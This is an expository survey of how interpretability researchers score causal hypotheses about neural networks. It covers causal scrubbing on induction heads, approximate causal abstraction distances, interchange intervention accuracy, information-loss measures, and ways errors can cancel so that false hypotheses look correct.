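*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the score to a small trained language model with two layers of eight attention heads each. An attention head moves information between positions in a text. It compares a query from the current position with keys from this and earlier positions to determine where to copy a value from. Two heads in the second layer appeared to be induction heads, which help the model continue repeated text. If "Castorp" has already appeared and the text now reads "Mrs Cast", an induction head finds the earlier "Cast" and raises the probability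 of "orp", which followed it.

The researchers measured the loss only after tokens (words or pieces of words) where repetition tends to be a good guide to what comes next. The model's own loss there was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when they replaced the outputs of the two induction heads with those from another text. They used 0.213 as the baseline in place of shuffled labels, so the percentages refer only to the 0.053 by which the two heads reduce the loss.

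The first hypothesis was close to the standard account of induction heads and made three claims:

- The value depends only on the token at the position the head looks at.
- The query depends only on the current token.
- The key depends only on one first-layer head, which always passes on the previous token.

The claims recovered 90, 51 and 79 per cent of the loss when tested separately, and 35 per cent (a scrubbed loss of about 0.194) when tested together. Some of the people who wrote an earlier paper on induction heads guessed the score roughly correctly after hearing a description of the experiment.

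The low score for the query suggested that the hypothesis left out information that the heads use to decide where to look. The researchers revised it five times:

1. All the first-layer heads can contribute, but only through the attention they pay on average to the current and previous tokens.
2. The query and the key can also depend on the token before those two.
3. Some first-layer heads look for earlier copies of the current token, which an average over many texts doesn't capture. For the query and the key, the researchers therefore stopped scrubbing three of these heads and the previous-token head.
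4. In the first layer, an earlier copy of a token carries the same information as the token itself. For the query, the three heads should therefore work as if they always looked at the current token. The key goes back to the second revision.
5. The previous-token head behaves unusually at certain points, such as after "a" or "an" and around some quotation marks. The researchers sorted positions into typical and atypical, and replaced the head's attention only with attention from a position of the same type.

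| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Revision 1 | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Revision 2 | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Revision 3 | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Revision 4 | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Revision 5 | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The third revision has the best score, but the researchers weren't satisfied with it. It scores well partly because it is less specific about what four of the first-layer heads do, and so allows fewer replacements. They accepted a score five percentage points lower to make the fourth revision more specific, then recovered three of those points with the fifth.

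The fifth revision is also false, as the researchers knew. At a full stop, the previous-token head tends to attend to the current token, while after "a" it attends two tokens back. The hypothesis puts both cases in the atypical group and treats them as interchangeable. It still improved the score, because treating all positions as interchangeable was a bigger mistake.

To test the fourth revision, the researchers first had to rewrite the network. They split the output of the three heads into two terms: what it would be if the heads always attended to the current token, and the difference between that and the actual output. The terms still add up to the original output, but scrubbing can now replace the second without changing the first. Rewriting lets researchers state many more hypotheses, but Chan and colleagues call it one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach because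 it is hard to say which rewrites to forbid. For example, if a network never makes a mistake and its loss is always zero, the rules allow a researcher to replace the whole calculation of the loss with the number zero.

### What the middling scores revealed

The scores helped find gaps in the hypothesis. They showed that its account of the value was nearly right from the start and that its account of the query was the weakest part. Each revision after the first addressed something the previous one had missed. The scores also supported the conclusion that induction heads in this small model use several sources, not only the previous-token head, to determine where they attend.

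A score of 35 or 89 per cent is much harder to interpret for the hypothesis as a whole, partly because small errors accumulate. In every row of the table, the combined score is within about one percentage point of the product of the three separate scores. For the original hypothesis, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36, and the measured score was 35 per cent. For the third revision, the product is 0.92 and the measured score was 91 per cent. This makes some sense for an attention head, because the query and key together determine how much of the value the head copies, so losing information in one weakens the contribution of the others.

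If the same pattern held for a hypothesis with ten parts, each of which recovered 97 per cent alone, the whole hypothesis would recover only about 74 per cent. The second revision scores similarly, at 76 per cent, but most of its shortfall comes from two parts. A middling score can therefore come from a few serious omissions or many slight ones, and researchers have to test the parts separately to find out which.

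The percentage also depends on which tokens researchers include. The hypotheses recovered less of the loss when it was measured on all tokens instead of only those where repetition helps. No threshold separates a good explanation from a bad one. The researcher who later admitted not knowing how to interpret these numbers would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95 per cent as basically correct. For lower scores, the suggested remedy was to judge explanations by their uses, such as helping people construct inputs that fool the network.

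### Scrubbing as a prediction

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers who developed causal scrubbing, interpreted the score differently in a comment on *Practical Pitfalls*. He said that scrubbing derives a particularly strong prediction from a hypothesis, which is that making all the allowed replacements at once will leave the network's average output unchanged. Researchers can then compare this prediction with what happens. Shlegeris regretted that the original write-up had instead presented the method as a test of hypotheses.

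A false hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing because it sometimes makes true predictions. For example, the average loss can stay the same because the replaced activations lower the loss on some inputs and raise it on others. A perfect score is evidence for the hypothesis, since it shows that one demanding prediction came true, but it doesn't prove the hypothesis.

Shlegeris had little sympathy with the objection that causal scrubbing sets too high a standard for circuits that contribute to a network's behaviour. Shlegeris argued that if the network has the structure the hypothesis describes, the replacements should not worsen its performance. By this logic, a score of 89 per cent refutes the hypothesis as stated, unless the shortfall is only sampling noise. The score does not show how serious the error is, however, and Shlegeris made an explicit exception for middling scores.

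Another question in the discussion was why researchers should make the fullest set of replacements, when a true hypothesis predicts that any smaller set will also be harmless. An opponent could instead search for the allowed set of replacements that makes the hypothesis look worst. The researchers who ran the digit experiment replied that testing the worst case would catch false hypotheses that pass on average, but would probably give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

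## Approximate causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing draws its replacements at random, but a critic could look for the replacements under which the hypothesis does worst. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) starts from this worst case and then relaxes it in several ways. The paper is about scientific models in general, and its main example is a climate model in which winds over the equatorial Pacific affect sea surface temperature. Earlier researchers had replaced the detailed maps of wind and temperature with one variable each, and one value of the temperature variable corresponded to El Niño. The coarse model's predictions were informative but not exact, so it would not meet the exact definition of abstraction.

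### The worst-case distance

The definition starts from a distance d between two states of the high-level model. The distance between the network L and the high-level model H is then

D(L, H) = max over u and i of d( τ(L(u, i)), H(u, ω(i)) )

Here u is an input, i is an intervention that the alignment can translate, and L(u, i) is the network's state when it runs on u with i applied. As before, τ translates states and ω translates interventions. H is an α-approximate abstraction of L if D is at most α, and an exact abstraction if D is 0.

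The original definition also covers models with different inputs, using the translation between inputs that gives the smallest distance. When the network and the algorithm read the same inputs, as in the equality task, researchers can fix the translation in advance.

The maximum covers only the interventions that the researcher allows. This choice matters because a network may behave unpredictably when its units are set to values that no input produces. Interchange interventions rule out the strangest settings by copying activations from runs on real inputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues contrast them with activation steering, which pushes activations in a chosen direction to control a model's output. Steering can work along a direction in which activations have the same value on every input. An interchange intervention on that direction would change nothing, so successful steering does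 not show that the network uses the direction to compute anything.

### Which errors count

Beckers and colleagues deliberately leave d open because different people care about different errors. In their illustration, a model has five variables, including a person's gender and height, and the distance between two states is

√( w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + … + w₅(x₅ − y₅)² )

The weights w express how much each variable matters to a researcher. A researcher with no interest in height gives it a weight of 0, so a model that is wrong only about height is a perfect approximation for them. The same model may be a poor approximation for a researcher who gives gender a weight of 0 instead.

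The main choice in scoring a causal hypothesis is whether to count errors in the intermediate variables. IIA compares only outputs, so it does not count them. After a swap, a later intermediate variable may hold the wrong value while the output is still right. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) therefore point out in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* that even a perfect IIA does not establish causal abstraction in the general sense.

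Researchers can also compare two causal models by their diagrams, for example by counting the pairs of variables whose connecting arrows differ. This count does not measure how much the models' predictions differ. A more refined method counts the pairs in which intervening on one variable affects the other differently in the two models. Beckers and colleagues object that this method still ignores the size of the difference. It also intervenes on only one variable at a time, although telling two models apart sometimes requires intervening on several variables together.

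### From the worst case to averages

A worst-case distance can depend entirely on one unusual combination of input and intervention. Beckers and colleagues note that people often use an abstraction to leave out rare cases. The ideal gas law, for instance, applies to gases in equilibrium. Similarly, someone who sets a room to 70°F does not expect the heater to reach that average with one corner superheated and the rest freezing. A fairly even temperature is much more likely if the heater has a fan.

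They therefore define three less strict distances:

- **Average over inputs.** For each intervention on the network, average the error over inputs, then take the worst intervention.
- **Chance of a large error.** For each intervention, find the probability of an error of at least β, then take the worst intervention. Beckers and colleagues write this out only for models with the same variables, but say that it extends to abstractions in the same way.
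- **Average over ways of carrying out an intervention.** For each high-level intervention, average over both inputs and the low-level interventions that could carry it out, then take the worst high-level intervention.

The last of these matters when one value of a high-level variable corresponds to many activation patterns. In the equality task, a researcher can set the right-pair variable to True by copying activations from a run with two triangles, two squares or two pentagons. These are all the same intervention under the hypothesis, but they may affect a trained network differently.

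An invented example shows how far the distances can differ. Suppose a hypothesis has one variable, X, which is either 0 or 1. Each value has a common activation pattern, used 90 per cent of the time, and a rare one, used the other 10 per cent. The output is a number, and there are ten equally likely inputs.

| Value of X | Activation pattern | Error on nine inputs | Error on the tenth | Average error |
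|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Common | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Rare | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Rare | 2 | 12 | 3 |

The same errors give four different results:

| Distance | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | How wrong can the hypothesis ever be? | 12 |
| Average over inputs | How wrong is it on average under the most damaging activation pattern? | 3 |
| Chance of an error of 10 or more | How often is it badly wrong under the most damaging pattern? | 10% |
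| Average over inputs and patterns | How wrong is it on average for the worst value of X? | 1 |

The rare pattern for X = 1 determines the first three results. In the last row it has a weight of only a tenth, which lowers the average error for X = 1 to 0.3 and makes X = 0 the worst value. All four distances still take a maximum over interventions. Averaging over the two values of X as well, with equal weight, would give 0.65.

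The two patterns for X = 1 have different effects, but the hypothesis does not distinguish them. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) observe in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* that most definitions of abstraction are not well defined in this situation, and they propose a broader notion, projected abstraction, that covers it. The distances above instead count the difference as an error.

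### Why simplifying the network first can enlarge an error

Beckers and colleagues prove that if an algorithm is an exact abstraction of a network, then a simpler algorithm whose predictions are always within α of the original algorithm's is an α-approximate abstraction of the network. The error stays the same because it was already measured in the high-level model.

The result changes if the researcher simplifies the network first and then finds an algorithm that is an exact abstraction of the simplified version. This is a common order of work in interpretability. For example, researchers often study a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues say is never perfect in practice. If every state of the simplified network is within α of the real one, the algorithm's error can still be as large as kα, where

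k = max over u and i of (distance after translation) / (distance before translation)

The alignment can turn a tiny difference in activations into a large difference in the high-level model. Suppose the simplified network is always within 0.02 of the real one, and the alignment translates a positive score as True and a negative score as False. After one intervention, the real network's score is −0.01 and the simplified network's is +0.01. These scores are 0.02 apart, but they translate to opposite answers, which we can count as a distance of 1. The ratio of the distance after translation to the distance before is 50. If no other case has a higher ratio, k is 50 and the bound kα is 50 × 0.02 = 1.

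The bound can also be too loose to be useful. If the two scores in another case were −0.001 and +0.001, k would be at least 500 and the bound at least 10, although two answers can never differ by more than 1. To find the real error, researchers have to test the algorithm against the original network rather than rely only on a good reconstruction score for the simplified one.

Beckers and colleagues also asked whether every approximate abstraction can be split into an approximation and an exact abstraction. If each high-level variable has its own separate group of low-level variables, there is always some network with the same variables but different mechanisms for which the hypothesis is exactly right. This supports only a partial yes, because the theorem does not guarantee that this network is close to the real one.

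Correcting the algorithm cannot always make a hypothesis exact. One of their examples has three variables in a chain, X₁ → X₂ → X₃, each copying the one before. The alignment groups X₁ and X₃ into one high-level variable and gives X₂ its own. The first high-level variable then affects the second because X₁ affects X₂, and the second affects the first because X₂ affects X₃. No algorithm without a loop can reproduce this, so the researcher has to change the alignment.

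### A metric as three choices

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a more general form, which defines a metric by three choices:

score = S over i drawn from P of Sim( τ(L after i), H after ω(i) )

Sim compares two states of the high-level model and returns a number. P is the distribution over interventions, which can include setting the input, and S is a summary statistic such as the mean or the maximum. If S is the maximum, the result is a worst-case distance, and P only determines which interventions are possible.

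A metric can fit the general form without testing any claim about a network's internal computation. For example, LIME explains an individual prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on nearby inputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that LIME's measure of fit has the same three parts as the general form: a distance between outputs, a uniform distribution over the nearby inputs, and a mean.

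The earlier example of sums rounded down to tens shows the effect of the summary statistic. For 27 + 15, the true sum of 42 rounds down to 40, but the high-level model adds 20 and 10 and gets 30, because it misses the carry. A last digit of 1 produces a carry only with 9, a 2 only with 8 or 9, and so on, so 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits give an error of 10. The other 55 give no error.

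| Summary statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean error | 4.5 |
| Median error | 0 |
| Largest error | 10 |
| Share of sums that match exactly | 55% |

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues report the mean. The other figures are equally correct, since they all summarise the same errors. The mean would suit someone who adds up many such sums and wants the total error, while the largest error would suit someone who needs a guarantee for each sum. The intervention distribution also matters, because if both last digits were always 5 or more, every sum would be wrong by 10.

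### The three metrics in one form

IIA fits the general form directly, with an exact match of outputs as Sim and the mean as S.

Causal scrubbing is harder to fit into the causal abstraction framework because it makes no interventions in the hypothesised algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues compare the network with a different high-level model, which has only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that indicates whether scrubbing has taken place. Flipping the switch should not change the behaviour under study. They describe the score as the share of cases in which the outputs are equal, so it is an average of exact matches, as in IIA.

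But Chan and colleagues compare average losses. Let b be the baseline loss, s the scrubbed loss and m the network's own loss, and let ℓ be the loss on a single input. Then

(b − s)/(b − m) = 1 − (s − m)/(b − m) = 1 − E[ ℓ(L after i) − ℓ(L) ]/(b − m)

The fraction of loss recovered therefore fits the general form if Sim is the signed change in loss on each input and S averages these changes and rescales the result. In the earlier example, the baseline loss is 1.0, the network loss is 0.2 and the scrubbed loss is 0.4, so the mean change is 0.2 and the score is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75 per cent.

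A signed change in loss is not a distance, which must be nonnegative, symmetric, and 0 only when two states are identical. The change is negative when a replacement lowers the loss, it switches sign if we exchange the two runs, and it can be 0 for two different wrong answers. The general form permits such a function, but the mean can then be small because positive and negative changes cancel.

| Metric | What it compares | Interventions | Summary |
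|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case distance | High-level states, using a chosen distance | All that the researcher allows | Maximum |
| IIA | Whether the outputs match | Swaps that the researcher chooses | Mean |
| Scrubbing as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe it | Whether the outputs match | Replacements that the hypothesis permits | Mean |
| Fraction of loss recovered | The signed change in loss | Replacements that the hypothesis permits | Mean, rescaled using the baseline |

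Matching outputs and comparing losses can give very different results. If the probability of the right answer drops from 99 to 51 per cent, IIA stays the same, but the cross-entropy loss rises from about 0.01 to 0.67.

The metrics also use different reference points. IIA compares the network's output after a swap with the hypothesised algorithm's output after the same swap, while the fraction of loss recovered uses the network's own average loss as its target. An interchange intervention with the same base and source leaves the network's output unchanged, so if the network often makes mistakes and the algorithm never does, IIA counts each ordinary mistake as a failure. The fraction of loss recovered does not penalise these mistakes, because they are already part of the network's own loss.

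### Consistency and information loss

All these metrics would give a good score to a hypothesis that predicts very little, as long as its predictions are right. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) gives an extreme example. One abstraction of a model of smoking and lung cancer has a consistency error of about 0.385, but one that reduces the whole model to a single point, and so contains no information, has an error of 0.

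Their solution is to translate in both directions. A high-level value usually corresponds to several low-level ones, so translating downwards spreads the probability evenly among them. An intervention can then start at either level, and researchers can compare the outcomes at either level, which gives four measures:

| Measure | Intervention starts in | Outcomes compared in |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency | Low-level model | High-level model |
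| Interventional information loss | Low-level model | Low-level model |
| Interventional superresolution information loss | High-level model | High-level model |
| Interventional superresolution consistency | High-level model | Low-level model |

Interventional consistency corresponds to the comparison used so far. To measure interventional information loss, researchers translate a low-level intervention upwards, run the high-level model and translate the result back down. They then compare this result with the one the low-level model produces directly. The two superresolution measures suit someone who starts with a coarse model and wants to do part of the work in a more detailed one.

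For example, suppose an intervention always leads to the first of four possible low-level outcomes. One hypothesis merges the outcomes into two pairs and correctly predicts the first pair. Another merges all four into one. Both have a consistency error of 0 because neither makes a false prediction. When their predictions are translated back into low-level outcomes, the first hypothesis gives the true outcome a probability of 1/2 and the second gives it 1/4. Zennaro and colleagues compare probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which gives information losses of about 0.56 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first hypothesis scores better because it retains more detail.

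For any one intervention and abstraction, information loss is at least as large as the consistency error, but the abstraction that minimises one may not minimise the other. Zennaro and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated medical model that includes smoking, a health index and car accidents, where they selected one abstraction to minimise the consistency error and another to minimise information loss.

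The abstraction selected for consistency was better at reproducing the health index. Its predictions differed from the detailed model's by less than one percentage point, compared with 9 and 12 points for the other abstraction. But when the researchers translated the results back into the detailed model and used them to predict car accidents, the order was reversed:

| Probability of a car accident | Without smoking | With smoking |
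|---|---|---|
| Detailed model | 68% | 77% |
| Abstraction selected for consistency | 26% | 34% |
| Abstraction selected for low information loss | 43% | 68% |

Neither abstraction predicted accidents well in the absence of smoking, so "best" here only means the better of the two. The result still bears on causal hypotheses about networks. A researcher who wants to predict a network's output needs consistency. One who wants to replace part of the network with a program and pass its output to later layers also needs the program to preserve whatever those layers use.

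These measures compare probabilities of outcomes, so a perfect match does not guarantee agreement on each case. Zennaro and colleagues give the example of two laboratories that refer patients for further tests. If the consistency error were 0, the laboratories would refer the same proportion of patients, but not necessarily the same patients.

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, repeat a warning from Beckers and Halpern that two models' outcomes may match for one particular distribution of inputs even though their mechanisms differ. A stricter criterion requires that, for every distribution over the low-level model's inputs, some distribution over the high-level model's inputs makes the outcomes match.

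### Recent measures of abstraction error

Researchers still disagree about whether to use the worst-case error or an average. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) takes the maximum distance between the result of abstracting before intervening and the result of intervening before abstracting. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) aggregates the error over environments and a distribution of interventions. Under this second measure, an error of 0 guarantees a match only for interventions that the distribution can draw, apart from exceptions with zero probability.

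Méloux and colleagues tested more than thirty metrics on ten simulated systems whose correct high-level explanations are generally agreed on. They then altered either the system or the explanation so that the two no longer matched. A good metric should accept the original pair and reject the altered one. Only metrics based on interventions did this reliably, and only if they included tests of the variables that the explanation leaves out.

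The variables that a hypothesis omits matter because the hypothesis implies that they have no effect. Swapping only the units that the hypothesis mentions does not necessarily test this implication. Causal scrubbing tests it, but the usual form of interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) does not intervene on the omitted variables.

Méloux and colleagues therefore propose a causal abstraction error that includes such tests. To compute it, they repeatedly sample a high-level intervention, a way of carrying it out and an input, measure the difference between the two models' results, and combine the differences. They also sample interventions on the omitted variables, which should leave the explanation's predictions intact. The measure passed every test on all ten systems, but the researchers designed it after seeing how the other metrics performed, and they specified every alignment by hand.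 The results are good evidence that omitted variables need testing, but they do not show how well the measure works when a search has fitted the alignment to the hypothesis.

### What a cutoff can mean

Researchers can turn any of these scores into a yes-or-no judgment by choosing a cutoff. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call a model an η-approximate abstraction if its score is above η. This makes sense when a higher score means closer agreement, as with IIA. A distance has to be below the cutoff, because otherwise larger errors would make it easier for the rounded sums to pass.

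The meaning of a passing result depends on the summary statistic. If the worst-case distance is at most α, every prediction is off by at most α for every allowed input and intervention. Researchers can confirm this guarantee only by checking every case or by proving it. Random sampling can reveal an error larger than α, but it can't rule one out among the untested cases.

A mean error gives a weaker guarantee. If errors can't be negative and their mean is α, the share of errors that are β or more is at most α/β. For the rounded sums, the mean of 4.5 implies that at most 45 per cent of errors are 10 or more, and the true share is exactly 45 per cent. Similarly, an IIA of 95 per cent means that 5 per cent of swaps fail under the chosen intervention distribution, but it does not show which swaps fail or how wrong their outputs are.

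The same reasoning does not work for the fraction of loss recovered, because changes in loss can be negative. A score of 95 per cent means only that the average loss rose by 5 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the network's own loss. It does not limit how many inputs had a large increase in loss.

Cutoffs on different metrics are therefore not interchangeable, and none of the definitions sets a value for α or η, so researchers have to choose one to suit the intended use. An error of 10 might be acceptable in a rough budget but not in a shop's till. If researchers work in stages, for example by abstracting a network to a circuit and the circuit to an algorithm, they have to allow for error at each stage. Zennaro and colleagues prove that, with their distance, the total error is at most the sum of the errors at the two stages, so if each stage passes a cutoff of 0.1, the total error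 is only guaranteed to be at most 0.2.

More than one hypothesis can also pass the same cutoff. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that the same circuit can have different interpretations at different levels of abstraction. Unless researchers restrict the alignment, no cutoff on IIA can separate the right algorithm from others that solve the task, under the assumptions of Sutter, Minder and colleagues' theorem.

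## When errors cancel

The fraction of loss recovered averages signed changes in loss, so a false hypothesis can get a perfect score when rises on some examples offset falls on others. Comparing outputs one input at a time exposes this. Errors can also cancel inside a single run, when two internal values are both wrong but their effects offset each other before they reach the output. Comparing outputs doesn't expose these errors because every output is right, so researchers have to intervene on one of the two values and leave the other alone.

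### Cancellation across examples

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives two small examples. In one, the correct answer is the XOR of two input bits (1 if exactly one of them is 1), and all four inputs are equally common. The network always returns the first bit, but the hypothesis is that it returns the second. Causal scrubbing can therefore replace any input with another that has the same second bit. The first bit of the replacement is random, so the network's answer is random too.

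| Input | Correct answer | Network's answer | Network's own loss | Average loss after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing changes the loss on every input, but the average is 0.5 both before and after. The researchers report this as 100 per cent of the loss recovered, but the percentage is undefined. Random labels also give a loss of 0.5, so the formula gives (0.5 − 0.5)/(0.5 − 0.5), or 0/0. The researchers noticed that the network does no better than random labels, so they added another example.

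In that example, the input is a list of numbers. The last is either 1 or −1, and the others are digits from 0 to 9. The correct answer is the sum of the list, but the network adds 2 to the sum, so it is always wrong by 2. The false hypothesis is that the network ignores the last number. Scrubbing then replaces the last number at random, with four equally likely results:

| Original last number | Replacement | Error after scrubbing |
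|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |

The mean error is still 2. Random labels give a loss of 6, so the fraction recovered is (6 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 100 per cent. This time the percentage is well defined, and the hypothesis gets a perfect score even though the network uses the last number every time.

### Why a bad network leaves more room

Both networks perform badly, which is what makes the cancellation possible. Most losses can't be negative, so replacements can't lower the average by more than the network's own average loss. If that loss is 0, no input can improve, and any increase shows up in full. Changing the size of the offset in the second example shows how the room grows:

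| Amount the network adds | Network's own loss | Scrubbed loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The hypothesis makes the same mistake in each row, and scrubbing changes the network's output by the same amounts, so the rows differ only in the network's accuracy. The result also depends on the choice of loss. With squared errors, an offset of 2 gives a loss of 4 before scrubbing and 6 afterwards, because raising an error from 2 to 4 adds more to the loss than lowering one from 2 to 0 removes.

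A false hypothesis can even make a bad network look better than it is. Suppose the hypothesis is that the XOR network returns 1 if either bit is 1. Scrubbing can then exchange 01, 10 and 11 with one another, and the average loss falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

Redwood Research gives a more extreme example in the appendix to its method. The input is a number and a game mode, easy or hard, and the task is to guess the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version that the network can't compute. A right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1 in easy mode, and the stakes rise to 10 and 20 in hard mode. Answering "I don't know" earns nothing in either mode. The network guesses in easy mode, where it averages 0.5 points, and answers "I don't know" in hard mode, so its overall average is 0.25.

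The false hypothesis correctly describes the guesses in easy mode but wrongly predicts that the network gives the correct answer in hard mode. Scrubbing can then replace a hard input whose answer is 1 with an easy input on which the network happens to guess 1. In hard mode, half of the "I don't know" answers become correct answers, which raises the average to 5 points. In easy mode, half of the guesses become "I don't know", which lowers the average to 0.25. The overall average rises from 0.25 to about 2.6, because scrubbing under this hypothesis uses the correct answers to choose the replacements.

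A gain of this kind can hide a second mistake. If the hypothesis also leaves out something the network needs, the two mistakes shift the average in opposite directions, and the score may end up near 100 per cent. Redwood Research describes a subtler source of such gains. Suppose a network's answers contain random noise with a variance of 1, and a researcher rewrites the noise as the sum of two equal halves. If scrubbing draws the halves from different inputs, the variance of their sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The noise then contributes half as much squared error as it does in the original network, so the hypothesis can omit something useful without visibly changing the score.

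### Cancellation inside a single run

Suppose a network receives three bits, a, b and c, and has to determine whether a and b differ. The hypothesis is that one unit, U, holds a, another unit, V, holds b, and the output is 1 if they differ. In fact, the network flips both bits whenever c is 1:

U = a ⊕ c

V = b ⊕ c

output = U ⊕ V = a ⊕ b

Here ⊕ is XOR. According to the hypothesis, U should be 1 and V 0 on the input (1, 0, 1), but U is 0 and V is 1. The output is still 1, which is correct. The two flips cancel on every input, so the network's output is always correct.

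To expose the error, we can swap one unit between inputs with different values of c. Take (1, 0, 1) as the base and (0, 0, 0) as the source, and replace only U. In the high-level model, a becomes 0 and b remains 0, so the output is 0. In the network, U becomes 0 but V is still 1, so the output is 1. There are 64 pairs of base and source, and c differs in half of them:

| Intervention | Share of outputs that match |
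|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Replace U and V from the same source | 100% |
| Replace one unit, with the same c in base and source | 100% |
| Replace one unit, with different c in base and source | 0% |
| Replace one unit, all pairs | 50% |

IIA is therefore 100 per cent if researchers always replace both units from one source, and no better than chance if they replace them one at a time. Any distance that compares only outputs also misses the error when both units are replaced from one source. A distance that also compares the intermediate variables detects the error even if no units are replaced, because both variables are wrong whenever c is 1.

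Causal scrubbing would normally detect this error too, because it uses separate inputs for U and V. These inputs differ in c half the time, which reduces accuracy to chance. It misses the error only if the hypothesis treats the two units as a single part that computes whether a and b differ, but that hypothesis is true because it doesn't specify what each unit holds.

If the network flipped both bits on every input, regardless of c, no interchange intervention would reveal it, because copying a unit's activation from a source also copies the flip. To detect it, a researcher would have to set one unit to a definite value. For example, setting U to 1 means a = 1 under the alignment, but V would still hold the opposite of b, so the network's output would be the opposite of the high-level model's. The mistake is only in how the alignment translates values, and exchanging 0 and 1 in the alignment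 would correct it. It still matters to anyone who wants to read or set the value of a in the network.

Errors can also cancel between whole components. A participant in the discussion of Redwood Research's appendix gave the example of a network that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) with three components. A hypothesis that includes only the first component matches the output perfectly but leaves out two components that affect it.

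Causal scrubbing would miss the omission, because by default it runs both omitted components on the same random example, x′. The scrubbed network computes sin(x) + sin(x′) − sin(x′), which is still sin(x). Replacing only one of the omitted components, or running them on different examples, would change the output. Redwood Research allows researchers to rewrite the network so that scrubbing chooses an example for each such component separately, but researchers have to suspect a reason to do this.

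### Compensation in language models

In language models, ablating a component often changes later components in a way that preserves part of the behaviour, which researchers call self-repair. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) investigated whether the later components start to compensate after the ablation or were already counteracting the ablated component.

They tested four language models on true and false statements. In each model, one or two neurons (the core) carried between 53 and 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the core's signal gradually. At a dose λ of 1, the core has its normal activation, at −1 it has its activation on the matching statement of the opposite kind, and at 0 it is halfway between. They then measured how much each later direction in the network contributed to the right verdict:

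contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the dose, and γ is the effect of the core's signal through that direction. The direction is a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it works against the core, and a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes on the core's signal.

Of the 81 directions that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The measured responses were close to straight lines, whereas a component that switches on only after damage would produce a flat line followed by a rise. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9 per cent of each direction's range. In a circuit for indirect object identification in the small language model GPT-2, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach fitted the same pattern,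 and all seven were counterweights.

In an invented example, the core directly adds 4λ to the margin between the right and the wrong verdict, and a counterweight adds −λ. Normally λ is 1, so the margin is 4 − 1 = 3. Ablating the signal by setting λ to 0 removes both contributions, so the margin falls by 3, which understates the core's direct contribution of 4. To measure that contribution, we have to change one part while holding the other fixed, as in the parity network. If we remove the core's contribution and hold the counterweight at −1, the margin falls from 3 to −1, a drop of 4.

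A causal hypothesis that includes the core but not the counterweights predicts the correct sign for the effect but the wrong size. IIA detects the error in size only if the missing counterweights would change the top answer. It is uncertain how common counterweights are in general, because Ahmad and colleagues selected the directions for their effect on words related to truth and falsity. They warn that the ratio of counterweights to relays is specific to this selection. The responses they measured are also linear only for doses between −1 and 1, and level off beyond full reversal.

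### Comparing before averaging

The simplest remedy for cancellation across examples is to examine the loss on each example, as *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends. In the offset example, the average error falls from 2 to 1 for lists that end in 1 and rises from 2 to 3 for lists that end in −1. The change depends on the last number, which the hypothesis ignores, so these losses also help locate the mistake. Some researchers at Redwood Research had already begun to check individual losses. However, a single number is much more convenient for comparing many versions of a hypothesis.

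Even the average for one example can hide a change. If the last number could also be 0, a list that ended in 0 would have errors of 1, 2 and 3 after different replacements, and the average would still be 2. One commenter suggested taking the absolute change in loss before averaging:

mean absolute change = E[ |ℓ(L after i) − ℓ(L)| ]

Applying this to each replacement separately gives 0.5 for the XOR example and 1 for the offset example, whereas the change in average loss is 0 in both. But two different outputs can have the same loss. If the last number were 2 or −2, replacing 2 with −2 would change the answer from 2 too high to 2 too low, and the measure would show no change.

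Another commenter suggested the Bayesian Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in loss by size and keeps their signs. The test would not help in the offset example, where rises of 2 and falls of 2 are equally common.

A more thorough remedy is to ignore the correct answers and compare the network's outputs after the replacements with its original outputs. Li and Janson (2024) measure the effect of ablations this way in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, though they note that distance from the correct labels is a common alternative. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls* proposed using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 only if they are identical. Researchers could also keep the original loss function and use the network's original outputs as the labels.

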